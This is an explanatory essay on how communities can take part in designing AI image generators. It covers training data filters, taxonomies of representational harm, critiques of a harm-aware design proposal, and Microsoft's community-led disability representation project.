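# Community participation in the design of AI image generators: the arguments for it and what it has changed

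## How image generators learn to depict people, and where communities can take part

An image generator, or text-to-image model, is a program that makes pictures from a written request. Examples include Midjourney, the generator in OpenAI's ChatGPT, and Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI released in 2022. Users often ask for pictures of people, and members of the group depicted often reject the result. Developers can find and fix bad depictions after release. They can also involve outsiders in making the tool, which is usually called participation. Participation ranges from a survey of opinions to a community's full control over a system.

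In *I don't see myself represented here at all*, Ghosh, Lutz and Caliskan (2024) interviewed 14 Stable Diffusion users about pictures of their own nationality or gender, with 50 pictures for each prompt. An Egyptian woman who looked through the results for "a person from Egypt" objected that the country "is a lot more than sands, pyramids and sphinxes". Ordinary training can produce such pictures without a programmer writing any rule about Egypt.

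### From noise to a picture

Many of the best-known image generators are diffusion models. To train one, developers take a photograph with its caption and spoil it with random speckle, which engineers call noise. Sometimes they add a little, sometimes so much that nothing of the photograph remains visible. A neural network, in effect a very large formula with adjustable numbers in it, receives the spoiled picture and produces an estimate of the noise that went in. The training program compares the estimate with the truth, nudges the numbers so that the error shrinks, and moves on to the next photograph. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Generation in the New Era*, a survey of the field, write the goal as

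$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_{\theta}(x_t, t)\rVert^2\right]$$

Here ε is the added noise, x_t is the picture at stage t of adding noise, ε_θ is the network's estimate of that noise, and θ is the network's adjustable numbers. The 𝔼 means an average over the training pictures. A text-to-image model also takes the caption as input.

To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise, uses a network to estimate the noise, subtracts part of that estimate, and repeats these steps until a clean picture remains. Early systems needed hundreds of rounds. The user's request guides every round. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), the paper behind Stable Diffusion, used cross-attention for this, a mechanism that lets the words of the request influence the network's estimate. It also ran the process on a compressed version of the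 picture instead of the full one, which greatly reduced the computation needed.

The network fills in details that a request leaves out, using patterns from training pictures whose captions used similar words. For example, "a person from Egypt" doesn't specify age, clothing or background, so the network supplies all three. Because training optimizes an average across all the pictures, a kind of picture that occurs a thousand times affects the network's numbers far more than one that occurs twice.

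Some newer generators use flow matching, a close relative of diffusion that learns a straighter path from noise to picture and needs fewer steps. Others are autoregressive models, which build an image piece by piece, much as a chatbot builds a sentence. OpenAI (2025) described the generator in GPT-4o as autoregressive, in contrast to its earlier DALL·E. All these generators learn from pictures paired with text, so the supply of pairs matters whatever the design.

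### Where the pairs come from

Most image-text pairs come from the web. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) describes how they are usually collected. A program goes through an archive of web pages and stores each image with its alt text, a description meant for people who cannot see the picture. Site owners often write alt text to please search engines, and many write none, so developers filter the pairs. The standard filter is CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns a picture and a text into two lists of numbers and scores how well the lists match. Developers discard pairs that score below a cut-off. LAION, a non-profit that publishes open training data, used this method to cut about 50 billion pairs to under 6 billion. These became LAION-5B, the source of Stable Diffusion's training data.

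Hong and colleagues reran the filter on 12.8 million image-text pairs from a similar collection and kept the best-scoring 30 percent. In a sample of the pairs, 48 percent of those with English text survived. Pairs from non-Western country domains were removed more often than pairs from Western ones, and less common languages tended to lose a larger share of their pairs. The gap between Western and non-Western countries narrowed when the researchers looked only at English text, which suggests that CLIP's training on English caused much of it. A Cairo family's photograph with an Arabic description would probably be less likely to pass the filter than a travel agency's picture of a pyramid with an English one. Among pictures with a single face, software counted 42 percent more men than women before the filter and 64 percent more after it, though such software makes mistakes about gender, so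 these figures are approximate.

A second common filter predicts how beautiful people would find a picture. Stability AI trained the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion on a collection that LAION had selected with such a program. In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) ran the program on 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Researchers commonly treat a score of 6.5 or more as a sign of high quality. None of the 13,269 images of Egyptian art or the 13,054 images of Islamic art scored that high, while 35 of the 2,289 European paintings did. None of the 30,011 images of Greek and Roman art reached 6.5 either, so the program seems to give lower scores to photographs of objects as well as to art from outside the West. Its predictions are based on ratings that came mainly from English-speaking photographers and Western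 AI enthusiasts.

Countries also differ in how often their pictures show people. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) reports how often captions in an older LAION collection name each country. China was named most often, but only 23 percent of those images showed a person. The United States had the most images with people, 603,457, while countries in Africa, South America and Southeast Asia had few for the size of their populations.

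These audits show where bias can enter, but not which training pictures led to the pharaonic images of Egyptians. Ghosh and colleagues hold the data partly responsible, but they call "bias in, bias out" far too simple an explanation.

Recent developers still filter their training data heavily. *Mage-Flow* (2026) describes reducing roughly 10 billion raw image-text pairs to 1.3 billion. *Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion-Image* (2026) describes a model still trained partly on LAION images, after a CLIP filter and an aesthetic filter, with machine-written captions replacing many of the originals. The *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial of extra filtering rules for properties such as brightness and image shape. A test model's score for drawing legible text fell from 0.52 to 0.12, and the team dropped the rules. The team noticed the damage because it had a test for text, and detecting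 a decline in how a model depicts a particular community would likewise require a test for that.

After this first round of training, developers fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller set of examples. For *JoyAI-Image* (2026), human experts set the quality standard for the pictures in that set. Developers can also gather preference data, records of which of two images people chose, and train the model to produce the kind that people prefer. Fine-tuning matters for participation because a small contribution can make up a much larger share of the examples. A thousand community photographs would be less than one picture in a million in a collection the size of Mage-Flow's, but they could dominate a fine-tuning set of a few thousand.

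### The kinds of harm

Researchers distinguish two broad kinds of harm. Allocational harm occurs when a system denies some people opportunities or resources. Representational harm lies in the depiction itself, for example when it stereotypes a group or leaves it out. A generator that handles someone's dialect badly may cause both, by depicting that person's community poorly and depriving them of a useful tool.

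*On Measures of Biases and Harms in NLP* (Dev, Sheng and colleagues, 2021) defines five kinds of harm, which Ghosh and colleagues apply to images as forms of representational harm.

- Stereotyping applies an overgeneralised belief about a group to its individual members. The Egyptians among sand and sphinxes are an example.
- Disparagement presents a group as less valuable or less deserving of respect. Ghosh and colleagues put Stable Diffusion's pictures of nonbinary people here, after a nonbinary interviewee described the faces as "women-lite".
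- Dehumanisation casts people as outsiders and strips away signs of shared humanity. For "a woman from Venezuela", the safety filter blacked out 8 of 50 pictures as unfit to show, and several of the rest were still sexualised.
- Erasure is the lack of adequate representation. An Indigenous woman from Bangladesh found nobody who looked like her among 50 pictures of women from her country.
- Unequal quality of service means that a system works better for some groups than for others. Taylor and colleagues cite studies in which Western companies' generators did worse with requests in Farsi or Bangla than in English.

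Dev and colleagues, writing about language systems, warn that the kinds of harm overlap and that the framing of a test can decide which harm it captures. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (2026) adds that poor service and erasure often occur together but need separate definitions and measures.

Avoiding erasure requires a judgement about how many pictures of a group are enough. Population counts cannot settle this, which is one reason to ask the people concerned. An urban Indian man in the interviews accepted that most pictures of Indians would be rural, since most Indians live in the countryside, but he still expected one or two that looked like him and got none. Dev and colleagues make a similar argument about female surgeons, who may be fewer than male ones but exist and should appear.

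### Where outsiders can take part

Image generators involve more people than their users. *Typology of Risks of Generative Text-to-Image Models* (Bird, Ungless and Kasirzadeh, 2023) distinguishes developers, people whose work supplies the training data, people who appear in that data, users, regulators, and anyone the outputs affect. Someone in the last group, such as a woman in Caracas, can be harmed by a depiction without ever using the generator.

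Community members can take part at seven stages. They can help define the generator's aim, including whose depiction it has to get right. They can supply pictures and captions, and they can annotate them, which means describing or labelling what they show. They can rate the outputs, test for failures and help decide whether to release the model. After release, they can help govern its use by setting terms, hearing complaints and ordering changes. Early choices limit later ones. For example, a rater choosing between two pictures of pyramids cannot ask for a third picture without them. Ghosh and colleagues want designers to aim at reducing harm from the start, and they call for involving users throughout.

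In *From Fake Perfects to Conversational Imperfects*, Guridi, Hwang and colleagues (2024) used an image generator as an aid in public consultation when they interviewed immigrants about a Los Angeles park. Using a generator this way is different from letting the public shape the generator.

People who take part at the same stage can have different amounts of power. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969), the classic treatment of this question, comes from American city planning. It draws on federal programmes for poor neighbourhoods and arranges participation in eight rungs. On the bottom two, manipulation and therapy, officials only pretend to involve people. On the next three, informing, consultation and placation, people can hear and speak, which Arnstein called tokenism when officials offered nothing more. On the top three, partnership, delegated power and citizen control,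 people have actual power over the decision.

Three degrees of community participation cover most cases for image generators. In consultation, people give their views and the developer decides. In a shared decision, neither the community nor the developer can decide alone. Under community control, the community decides.

Arnstein objected that consultation alone "offers no assurance" that anyone will act on what citizens say. It can still work, as it did in Denver, where planners had assumed that residents needed consumer education. Residents explained that the overpriced local shops also gave them credit and cashed their cheques, and the two sides agreed to set up credit institutions instead. But the planners could have ignored the residents. In Philadelphia, a residents' organisation won five of the eleven seats on the policy committee, and no plan could go to the city council until officials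 had negotiated their differences with the organisation. Even there, the council kept a final veto. Arnstein conceded that her ladder of participation simplifies, since real life might have 150 rungs and neither the powerful nor the powerless form a single bloc.

Most participation in AI design has given participants little control. In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) describe four modes of participation: consulting people, including them in discussion of options that others have set, collaborating with them on designs, and letting them own the process. They reviewed 80 research papers on AI projects that reported participatory methods. All 80 projects let participants influence the user interface, but only 8 let them shape the system's purpose, and only 8 gave them input into the model itself, such as its features or training goal. In 74 projects,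 the project leaders picked most of the participants. Three projects involved community members from beginning to end, and none let them rule out the use of AI.

The review covers AI in general, from hiring to social robots, and includes only work that researchers chose to publish, so it cannot be used to estimate a rate for image generators. It does show how wide a range of practices can be called "participatory". Delgado and colleagues do not claim that ownership is the right goal for every project. Several of the 12 researchers they interviewed had wanted to give participants more power but lacked the time, money or permission.

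### Six levels of change

Claims that participation "worked" can refer to very different results. A scale of six levels keeps them apart:

1. New knowledge of a harm, such as the Egyptian interviewee's objection.
2. New criteria or tests, which state what a good depiction is or measure how far a model falls short.
3. New data: pictures, captions or ratings from the community.
4. Different images from a research model, one that a study has altered and tested.
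5. Different images from a released product that the public uses.
6. Lasting decision rights over the system.

Each step up needs something that the one below does not provide. A complaint about pyramids provides knowledge, but a test also needs a limit on the share of pictures that may contain one. A test only scores pictures, so someone still has to find better ones, pay for them and get the consent of the people in them.

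New data may never reach a model, or may reach it in altered form. A CLIP filter could discard pictures with captions in a language it handles badly, an aesthetic filter could give them low scores, and a captioning program could replace a community's own words with generic ones. The data that remains may be too little to affect the model when mixed with a billion other image-caption pairs. Researchers can avoid these losses by fine-tuning a model on the new data alone. Such a study can reach level 4 without showing that a commercial pipeline would give the same result.

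A change to a research model reaches a product only if the company behind the product wants it. The product also includes safeguards beyond the model. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes checks on the request before generation and on the finished picture before the user sees it, and either can block a picture that the model alone would have produced. Outsiders may also be unable to tell whether a company used their contribution. The card mentions public web data, partners' data, and material from users and human trainers, but names no specific collection. Taylor and colleagues found that Stability AI was similarly vague about a 2024 version of Stable Diffusion, though it had earlier been open about using LAION.

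A product that has improved can get worse again with the next version, and a community that was only consulted cannot prevent that, so decision rights should be counted separately from improvements to the product. Arnstein's test of partnership was that neither side could change the ground rules alone. Decision rights do not guarantee better pictures, though. Arnstein took seriously the worry that poor communities would gain control without enough money to succeed.

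The levels also don't have to occur in order. A company can improve its pictures of Egyptians without involving any Egyptians, by rebalancing its data or invisibly rewriting users' requests. That would be a change at level 5, but not evidence that participation helped. To credit participation, a study has to compare the result with what the developer would have achieved without the community, ideally with the same amount of new data and the same training.

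## The case for designing against harm from the start

The proposal to involve communities in designing image generators grew out of studies that showed people the output of finished ones. For *AI's Regimes of Representation*, Qadri, Shelby and colleagues (2023) worked with 36 people who knew Pakistan, India or Bangladesh well, most of whom worked in academia, museums or the arts. Each attended two 90-minute focus group sessions with others who knew the same country. In the first session, they discussed what makes a depiction of their culture good or bad, and afterwards they suggested prompts. The researchers turned the suggestions into 120 prompts, ran each on two of four generators, and showed participants a selection of the images in the second session.

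Some pictures missed their subject altogether. A request for Heer Ranjha, a Punjabi love story about a couple from farming country, produced a lone man who looked like a monarch. Others replaced a culture with a dominant neighbouring one, as when pictures of Bangladesh's Language Day contained Hindi text. Old tropes were common too. A Pakistani participant had hoped pictures of daily life in Peshawar would show the city's markets, frescos and woodwork, but got "a dusty street with a few rickshaws". Qadri and colleagues called their study community-centred rather than participatory because, for reasons of time and safety, they had chosen which pictures to show.

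Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2024) held five focus groups with 25 Indians for *Do Generative AI Models Output Harm While Representing Non-western Cultures*. They generated pictures live with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and took follow-up prompts so that participants could try to correct what they disliked, but the corrections failed. "Indian people in Western attire" still produced women in sarees, and "Indian woman from South Bombay", one of the richest districts in the country, produced much the same village women as "Indian woman". The researchers called this exoticism, the overuse of certain features of a culture at the expense of accurate detail. They also described cultural misappropriation, in which details from one subculture appear in another, as when pictures of Indian dance combined poses from Odissi, an eastern style, with ornaments closer to the southern Bharatanatyam. The groups had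 no Muslim members and only one person from the north-east, so participants could notice that Muslims and north-easterners were missing from the pictures but could say little about how they would want to appear.

Disabled people had similar complaints. Mack, Qadri and colleagues (2024) held eight focus groups with 25 disabled people for *They only care to show us the wheelchair*. The participants kept seeing the same reductive archetypes for each disability. They also objected that users had to be good at wording prompts to get varied pictures.

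All of these researchers ended with advice for developers. Ghosh, Lutz and Caliskan went further and proposed a different way of designing the tools.

### The study behind the proposal

They built on an earlier computational study by two of the three. According to the University of Washington, it found that Stable Diffusion over-represented light-skinned men when prompted for "a person", sexualised some women of colour and neglected Indigenous peoples. The researchers had measured the pictures without asking anyone about them. The new study reused the 136 prompts, which requested a front-facing photo of a person, a man, a woman or a person of nonbinary gender. Some prompts gave no place, and the others named one of six continents or 27 countries. Stable Diffusion 2.1 generated 50 pictures for each prompt, 6,800 in all.

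In October and November 2023, the researchers hired 133 crowdworkers through Prolific, a website for online studies. Each worker saw the 50 pictures for "a person" and placed 20 of them in a diamond-shaped grid. The picture closest to what the worker expected Stable Diffusion to produce went in the single cell at the top, and the one furthest from it went in the single cell at the bottom. Pictures in the same row counted as equal, so workers didn't have to rank all 20 individually.

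The researchers compared these diamonds with a measure of how typical each picture was of its set, which they called intra-set cosine similarity. A computer turns each picture into a list of numbers. The cosine similarity of two lists a and b is

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

The top line multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds up the results. The bottom line is the product of the lists' magnitudes, each of which is the square root of the sum of the list's squared numbers. In this study the score runs from 0 for very different pictures to 1 for identical ones. A picture's intra-set score is its average similarity to the other 49.

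Suppose three pictures are each represented by two numbers: A = (4, 3), B = (3, 4) and C = (0, 5). Each has magnitude 5, so the similarity of A and B is (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96. For A and C it is 15/25 = 0.60, and for B and C it is 20/25 = 0.80. Each picture's average similarity to the other two is therefore 0.78 for A, 0.88 for B and 0.70 for C, which makes B the most typical and C the least. If people like C best, the picture closest to what they expect is the least typical of the generator's output.

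The results for "a person" were similar. Scores ranged from 0.67 to 0.83. The picture that crowdworkers most often put in the top two rows scored 0.73 and ranked 40th of the 50, and the runner-up ranked 38th. Crowdworkers put the third most typical picture, which scored 0.81, in the bottom cell of 39 diamonds.

The workers agreed more about which picture fit worst than about which fit best. Almost three in ten chose the same worst picture, while only one in seven put the favourite in the top two rows. That was 19 placements, compared with eight for an average picture. Ghosh and colleagues treat the highest-scoring picture as Stable Diffusion's closest match to the prompt, but the calculation never uses the prompt and can only identify the picture most like the others. Workers were also asked what they expected from the generator, which may not be what they wanted. Someone who expects AI to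 produce stereotypes could put a stereotype at the top. The workers judged only one of the 136 prompts, and only eight workers came from Asia, compared with 34 from Mexico and 26 from the United Kingdom.

The evidence of harm comes from interviews with the 14 Stable Diffusion users, who filled in diamonds for two prompts about their own gender or nationality and explained their choices. A Canadian man of Asian descent found nobody he could identify with in 100 pictures of Canadians. A Chinese woman noticed people in masks, which she attributed to Covid, and the researchers linked this association to hate crimes against Asians during the pandemic. The blacked-out pictures left the Venezuelan woman "too mad to talk" for the first minutes of the task. The pictures of Mexican women also included one black square.

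The researchers checked some of the complaints by computer. After a nonbinary interviewee called the faces "women-lite", the researchers compared the pictures of nonbinary people with those for "woman" and "man". The similarity scores were 0.64 to 0.78 for "woman" and only 0.38 to 0.46 for "man", which is good support for the remark.

A weaker check concerned the Venezuelan interviewee's remark that the women all had the same nose. The researchers took the set's similarity scores, 0.62 to 0.79, as confirmation that the pictures were too alike. But the scores for "a person" were even higher, and any 50 front-facing portraits will have a lot in common. To judge whether the pictures were too alike, the researchers would need the scores for 50 photographs of real Venezuelan women.

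### What harm-aware design asks for

According to Ghosh and colleagues, designers usually look for problems that many users share, build something to solve them, and learn about the harms after release. They count their own paper as an example, since it documents harm in a tool that people were already using. Under harm-aware design, a team would make reducing harm a priority throughout. The proposal's four parts cover the people involved, the data, the conditions for release and the period after release.

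Users take part throughout, in several rounds of testing and revision. The team treats them as people with histories and values, not merely as suppliers of data. It also employs at least one ethicist. The authors worry that technical teams assume their designs are ethical because they know ethical principles. An ethicist working alongside the engineers could anticipate harms, look for their sources and keep track of whose identities the design leaves out.

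The data practices start from the idea that people should help define how a generator represents them. They can refuse to take part or withdraw later. Collecting the data can itself endanger some people. Many transgender people avoid recording their gender in official documents for fear of violence or legal trouble, and a training set could expose them to the same risks. Designers also have to give the community something in return, and the community decides what is meaningful. Because members of a community disagree, designers should meet several groups from it separately. In the South Asian focus groups, Pakistani and Bangladeshi participants noticed that the generated "South Asian" people looked Indian, but Indian participants did not mention this.

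Ghosh and colleagues would also release a generator only if its harm score were low enough. Developers already score generators on Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how closely a set of generated pictures resembles a set of reference pictures, and on CLIP's rating of how well a picture matches its prompt. Ghosh and colleagues want harm to count as much as these measures. They would give more weight to harm to historically marginalised groups than to harm to privileged ones, though they don't want designers to rank racism against sexism.

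Which harms to measure depends on where people will use the tool. Advocates of designing against harm from the start say a generator for India has to deal with caste. *Interpretations, Representations, and Stereotypes of Caste within Text-to-Image Generators* (Ghosh, 2024) found that Stable Diffusion equated being Indian with being high-caste. It showed Dalits, who are at the bottom of the caste system, in rural areas and at protests. A test that covered only race and gender would miss these stereotypes.

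After release, designers keep asking users about harm and revising the tool. If the tool continues to cause harm, they should be willing to take it down or switch off part of it, as Google did when it suspended its generator's ability to make pictures of people. Where other companies need a licence to build on the tool, its designers should examine each proposed use first.

### Where the idea comes from

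Ghosh and colleagues borrowed the central idea from accessibility researchers, who argue that designers should make a product usable by disabled people from the start instead of adding accessibility features later.

The proposal also resembles value-sensitive design, a method in which designers identify everyone a technology affects, list what those people value and consider the consequences for them. Ghosh and colleagues don't name the method, but they too want design decisions to honour people's values. Weisz, Muller and colleagues at IBM had already recommended value-sensitive design for generative AI in *Toward General Design Principles for Generative AI Applications* (2023). One of their seven principles was to design against harms. They wanted designers to work directly with users and with people the tool affects indirectly, to learn what harms them and negotiate conflicts between their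 priorities. They added that their principles still needed validation in real settings.

The comparison with accessibility is limited because it is harder to plan for everything a generator might do than to plan a ramp. An architect who plans a ramp before construction knows what it has to do, and often avoids the expense of rebuilding the entrance. A generator can give a different picture each time it gets the same request, a property that Weisz and colleagues call generative variability, and its users can ask for almost anything. Ghosh and colleagues accept that the designers of a general tool cannot foresee every use of it, and that what people find in real use must take precedence over even the most rigorous testing before release. Their disagreement with those who would rather repair a released model is therefore partly about emphasis.

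### How well the argument holds

The case requires showing both that Stable Diffusion produced harmful pictures and that developers could have found the harm before release. The interviews strongly support the second point. Interviewees noticed the pyramids, masks and black squares in sessions of an hour or less. Paying the 14 interviewees 20 dollars each cost 280 dollars. Even with the researchers' time added, that is very little compared with the cost of training a generator.

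Software could have found some of these harms without interviews, since the earlier study had already detected the sexualised images of women and the absence of Indigenous people. But the comparison between nonbinary faces and women's faces came from something an interviewee said, and the problem was easy to measure once that person had pointed it out.

The study has no evidence on whether the proposed process would have led to better pictures, because nobody built a generator this way or compared one with a generator built in the usual way. The study reached only the first of the six levels on the scale.

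Stability AI's model produced harmful depictions even though more than 10,000 people had taken part in a beta test, a trial before the official launch, that covered 1.7 million images. This might seem to count against the proposal, but Ghosh and colleagues answer that the testing must have been poor or, on the most generous reading, that the company failed to repeat it after launch. They also point out that the company did not state in its launch announcement what kinds of images the testers made or what the test examined. If the testers were looking for attractive pictures, they could easily have missed stereotypes.

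This is a reasonable answer, but it makes the proposal harder to carry out. If such a large test can miss the problem, "extensive user involvement" is too vague a requirement, because a developer would need to know who should take part, what they should look for and who has to act on their findings. In any case, the beta test cannot settle the matter because it took place before the launch, and the interviewees judged version 2.1, a later release.

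The release rule is the boldest and least finished part of the proposal. Ghosh and colleagues give no formula for harm, no pass mark and no weights, though the choice of weights can decide which model is released. They accept the objection that no generator could be free of harm, and ask developers to warn users and prepare a way of recording the harms that remain.

Suppose a minority makes up a tenth of the population. Model A produces harmful pictures of the majority 2 percent of the time and of the minority 20 percent of the time. Model B's rates are 6 percent for the majority and 10 percent for the minority.

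| Weight on harm to the minority | Model A's harm score | Model B's harm score | Less harmful model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent (its share of the population) | 3.8 | 6.4 | A |
| 20 percent | 5.6 | 6.8 | A |
| 50 percent | 11.0 | 8.0 | B |

Doubling the minority's weight does not change the result here, because model B comes out ahead only once the weight passes about 29 percent. A developer could follow the instruction to give marginalised groups more weight and still release the model that treats them worse. *Towards Globally Responsible Generative AI Benchmarks* (Qadri, 2023) suggests some groundwork for such a test, including prompts that communities help to write and several tiers of community evaluation. These would improve the measurements, but somebody would still have to choose the weights.

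A similar problem affects the data. Ghosh and colleagues want designers to collect data in proportion to the size of each community while taking care not to harm small ones. Proportional data would have been enough for the urban Indian man who found nobody like himself. According to the census figure that Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues cite, about 35 percent of Indians live in urban areas, so the chance that a random set of 50 Indians would include none of them is less than one in a billion. Proportional data would do much less for the Indigenous woman from Bangladesh. If a group makes up 1 percent of a country, a random set of 50 people has about a 60 percent chance of including none of its members. For her to see someone from her community regularly, the generator would have to show it more often than its share of the population, and again somebody would have to decide how much more.

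The authors interviewed eight women, three men and three nonbinary people. They concede that having more women than men is why they heard so many complaints about missing women in the pictures of "a person" from a given country. Anyone can check that complaint by counting the men in the pictures, regardless of who was interviewed. The authors also concede that the sample may be too small to generalise from. They interviewed at most two people per country and asked nobody to speak for a whole culture, since that would repeat the flattening of cultures they object to in Stable Diffusion. This is a fair defence of interviews as a way to discover harms, but a release rule also needs evidence of how often a harm occurs and how widely the group sees it as one.

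Withdrawal also has a practical limit. Ghosh and colleagues cite the precedent of WizardLM 2, a language model that Microsoft published and then removed, by their account because users had flagged toxic outputs. The headline of the 404 Media article they rely on gives a different reason, a missed safety test, and adds "But Now It's Everywhere". Stable Diffusion is also free to download, so Stability AI can stop offering a version but cannot delete the copies on other people's computers. Withdrawal, the last part of the proposal, is therefore weak for open models, which is a strong reason to take the earlier parts seriously.

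### Later work on the proposal

Ghosh and colleagues described their approach as unfinished, invited organisations to try it and offered to help. Researchers have since taken up parts of it. *Going PLACES* (2026) describes working with local people and universities in India, Nigeria and Ghana on participatory red teaming, a deliberate search for a model's failures. *Back to the communities* draws on workshops with 59 people to evaluate the cultural sensitivity of image generators, a task it calls inherently complex because cultural sensitivity is fluid. *Harm is not Universal* (2026) calls for community-specific ways of detecting toxic content, which is close to the demand that developers define harm in context. None of these projects took a generator through the whole process, from its first data to a decision about release.

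Engineers have reached part of the same conclusion for different reasons. *SafeGen* (2025) criticises filters added after the fact as brittle and easy to get around, and proposes building safeguards into the generation process. Someone can accept this argument for early safeguards without supporting community participation.

The findings about Stable Diffusion 2.1 describe an older model, and audits of current models are needed to show what has changed. A newer model is not necessarily less harmful, though. In *Bias Amplification in Stable Diffusion's Representation of Stigma Through Skin Tones*, Wilson, Ghosh and Caliskan (2025) examined the skin tones that several versions of Stable Diffusion give to people with stigmatised identities. They warned of increased representational harm from the later Stable Diffusion XL, even though users prefer its pictures to those of the other models in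 the study. This supports scoring harm separately, because a developer who relied only on popularity would choose XL.

Sourojit Ghosh, first author of the 2024 proposal, has changed position on data. In *Documenting Patterns of Exoticism of Marginalized Populations within Text-to-Image Generators*, Ghosh, Gautam and colleagues (2025) used Stable Diffusion to generate 25 pictures for each prompt, showing people from 16 countries doing everyday things such as cooking or hiking. They compared these with plain pictures of a person from the same country. The average similarity was 0.40 for the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, meaning that the activity changed the picture a good deal. It was 0.74 for 13 countries in Asia, Africa, Latin America and Oceania, and 0.88 for Papua New Guinea. Pictures of Mexicans showed them wearing sombreros while playing football, hiking and cooking.

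In 2024 the proposed remedy included collecting data together with communities. In 2025 the researchers declined to recommend more data collection from Indigenous people. They called the belief that better data gives better outputs a "band aid" and pointed to the harm that data collection has done to marginalised people in the past. Instead, they favoured tools for particular regions, such as Kalaido.ai, an image generator that works in 17 Indian languages. They also suggested that a generator should ask users what they mean, for example whether they want sombreros in a picture of Mexicans. Such questions would spare communities the risks of handing over data, but they would leave the choice to users who may know nothing about Mexico. A model that has learned few other ways to draw Mexicans also may not do much better when told to leave out the sombreros.

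Users' own wishes can also lead to stereotypes. In *Interface Support for Evaluating Disability Bias in AI-Generated Images*, Mack, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied how an interface could help people write prompts and judge the results. Their participants wanted the people in the pictures to "look" disabled, which sometimes perpetuated stereotypes by accident. But a picture with no visible sign of disability may seem to leave disabled people out. Knowing which harms to avoid is not enough for a designer to decide what to draw instead, so some researchers, including Thieme, Marques and colleagues (2026), have shifted their focus from harm to what good representation would be.

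## The case for starting from how communities want to be seen

A developer who has heard every complaint about a generator's pictures of blind people still has to decide what the pictures should show instead. Some researchers therefore start by asking a community what a good picture of its members looks like, then judge generators against the answer. *Engaging Communities Meaningfully in Defining Disability Representation for AI Image Generation* (Thieme, Marques and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of this approach.

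The Microsoft researchers spent three months with three organisations. Kilimanjaro Blind Trust Africa supports more than 3,000 learners with vision impairments in 250 Kenyan schools and colleges. The Short Stature Society of Kenya has more than 600 members. Little People of America, which represents people with dwarfism in the United States, has more than 7,500 members.

An internal review at Microsoft influenced the choice of groups. Two disability experts examined pictures that an off-the-shelf generator had produced for 662 prompts about ten main types of disability. Of the prompts, 612 were ordinary requests and 50 were attempts to provoke bad output. Defects were more common in the pictures of people with dwarfism and of blind and low-vision people. The two conditions also pose different problems for a generator, because dwarfism is visible in the body, while viewers often recognise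 blindness only from an object such as a cane.

### Why not begin with the bad pictures

Researchers studying representational harm often show people poor pictures of their own group and record their reactions. Thieme and colleagues object that this puts the burden on the people the pictures insult. The Venezuelan woman in the Stable Diffusion interviews, for example, was too angry to talk at first. In Mack and colleagues' focus groups, disabled people worried that generators would reproduce society's stereotypes. Red teaming can be even more demanding, because participants have to provoke the offensive output themselves. Thieme and colleagues cite warnings that such work can exploit marginalised people and damage their mental health.

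A list of faults also doesn't specify what the images should show instead. Suppose a generator puts blindfolds on blind people and its developer trains it to stop. It might then draw every blind person as a white man with sunglasses, a cane and a guide dog. Few viewers would find that offensive. But the blind trust's representative kept finding this stock image online, and he did not think it reflected his community. Cecily Morrison, who co-leads the project, makes the same point in Microsoft's *Why better AI starts with the people it often misses*. She says developers already try to remove offensive output, but "We also have to get to good."

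The remaining argument is that communities should decide how they are represented. "There isn't a ground truth for how people should be represented," Thieme says in Microsoft's *A new approach to AI data puts communities in charge*, so a community has to negotiate its own answer. That is difficult if researchers have already chosen the pictures and the questions. Bennett, Kane and Harrington addressed part of this problem in *Toward Community-Led Evaluations of Text-to-Image AI Representations* (2025) by having 21 people with disabilities, health conditions or accessibility needs write their own prompts. The participants chose the subjects, but they were still reacting to the generator's images. Thieme and colleagues wanted communities to start from photographs of their own lives.

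### From ten pictures to 300 ratings

One person from each organisation volunteered as project lead and worked on it three days a week, or about 39 days over the three months. Microsoft paid the organisations under contract.

When the researchers tested their questions on colleagues, people asked about their community's values gave abstract answers, such as "independence", that were hard to turn into a picture. So each lead began with a "pinboard" of at least ten pictures that represented the community well. For each picture, the lead explained why they had chosen it, what made it good and what outsiders should learn from it. The blind trust's lead chose two smiling girls in school uniform using digital Braille devices in front of shelves of bulky Braille books. To him, it showed how digital Braille was opening up education and challenged the belief that blind girls would not benefit from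 schooling.

Next, the leads made a "magazine" with a cover and five feature pages, each with one main picture and three supporting ones. The limited space made them decide which themes mattered most and how much variety each needed. The format also made them think about readers. The American lead had a photograph of entertainers with dwarfism on stage, which could have suggested that they were being exploited for laughs. She cropped it again to include the audience, who were also members of the community.

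The leads then took their themes to other members, using their organisation's usual methods. Microsoft supplied slides, webinars and answers to common worries, such as whether a member's face might appear in a generated picture.

After that, each lead assembled a Community Library, a collection of about 400 photographs with notes that software can read. Microsoft's online tool, the Community Library Creator, suggested five themes with four sub-themes each and about 20 photographs per sub-theme. The lead wrote why each photograph was a good representation, and OpenAI's GPT-4o turned that reason and the photograph into a prompt, which the lead could correct. Finally, the lead drew and labelled up to five boxes around the people, animals or objects that mattered.

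One photograph shows a blind shop owner and a sighted assistant arranging products on shelves. An ordinary caption might include only that. The lead explains in a note that the systematic arrangement lets the owner remember her stock and run the shop with little help. A stranger would be unlikely to guess that the tidy shelves are part of what makes the picture good.

In the last step, the researchers took five prompts from each of about 20 sub-themes, 100 per community, and ran each prompt on three generators: OpenAI's GPT-Image-1, Google's Imagen 4 Ultra and Stability AI's Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo. The leads scored the roughly 300 pictures per community from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good) and could add comments. One community did not provide all the ratings, according to *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), a follow-up that used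 the same three libraries.

### The stepping stool

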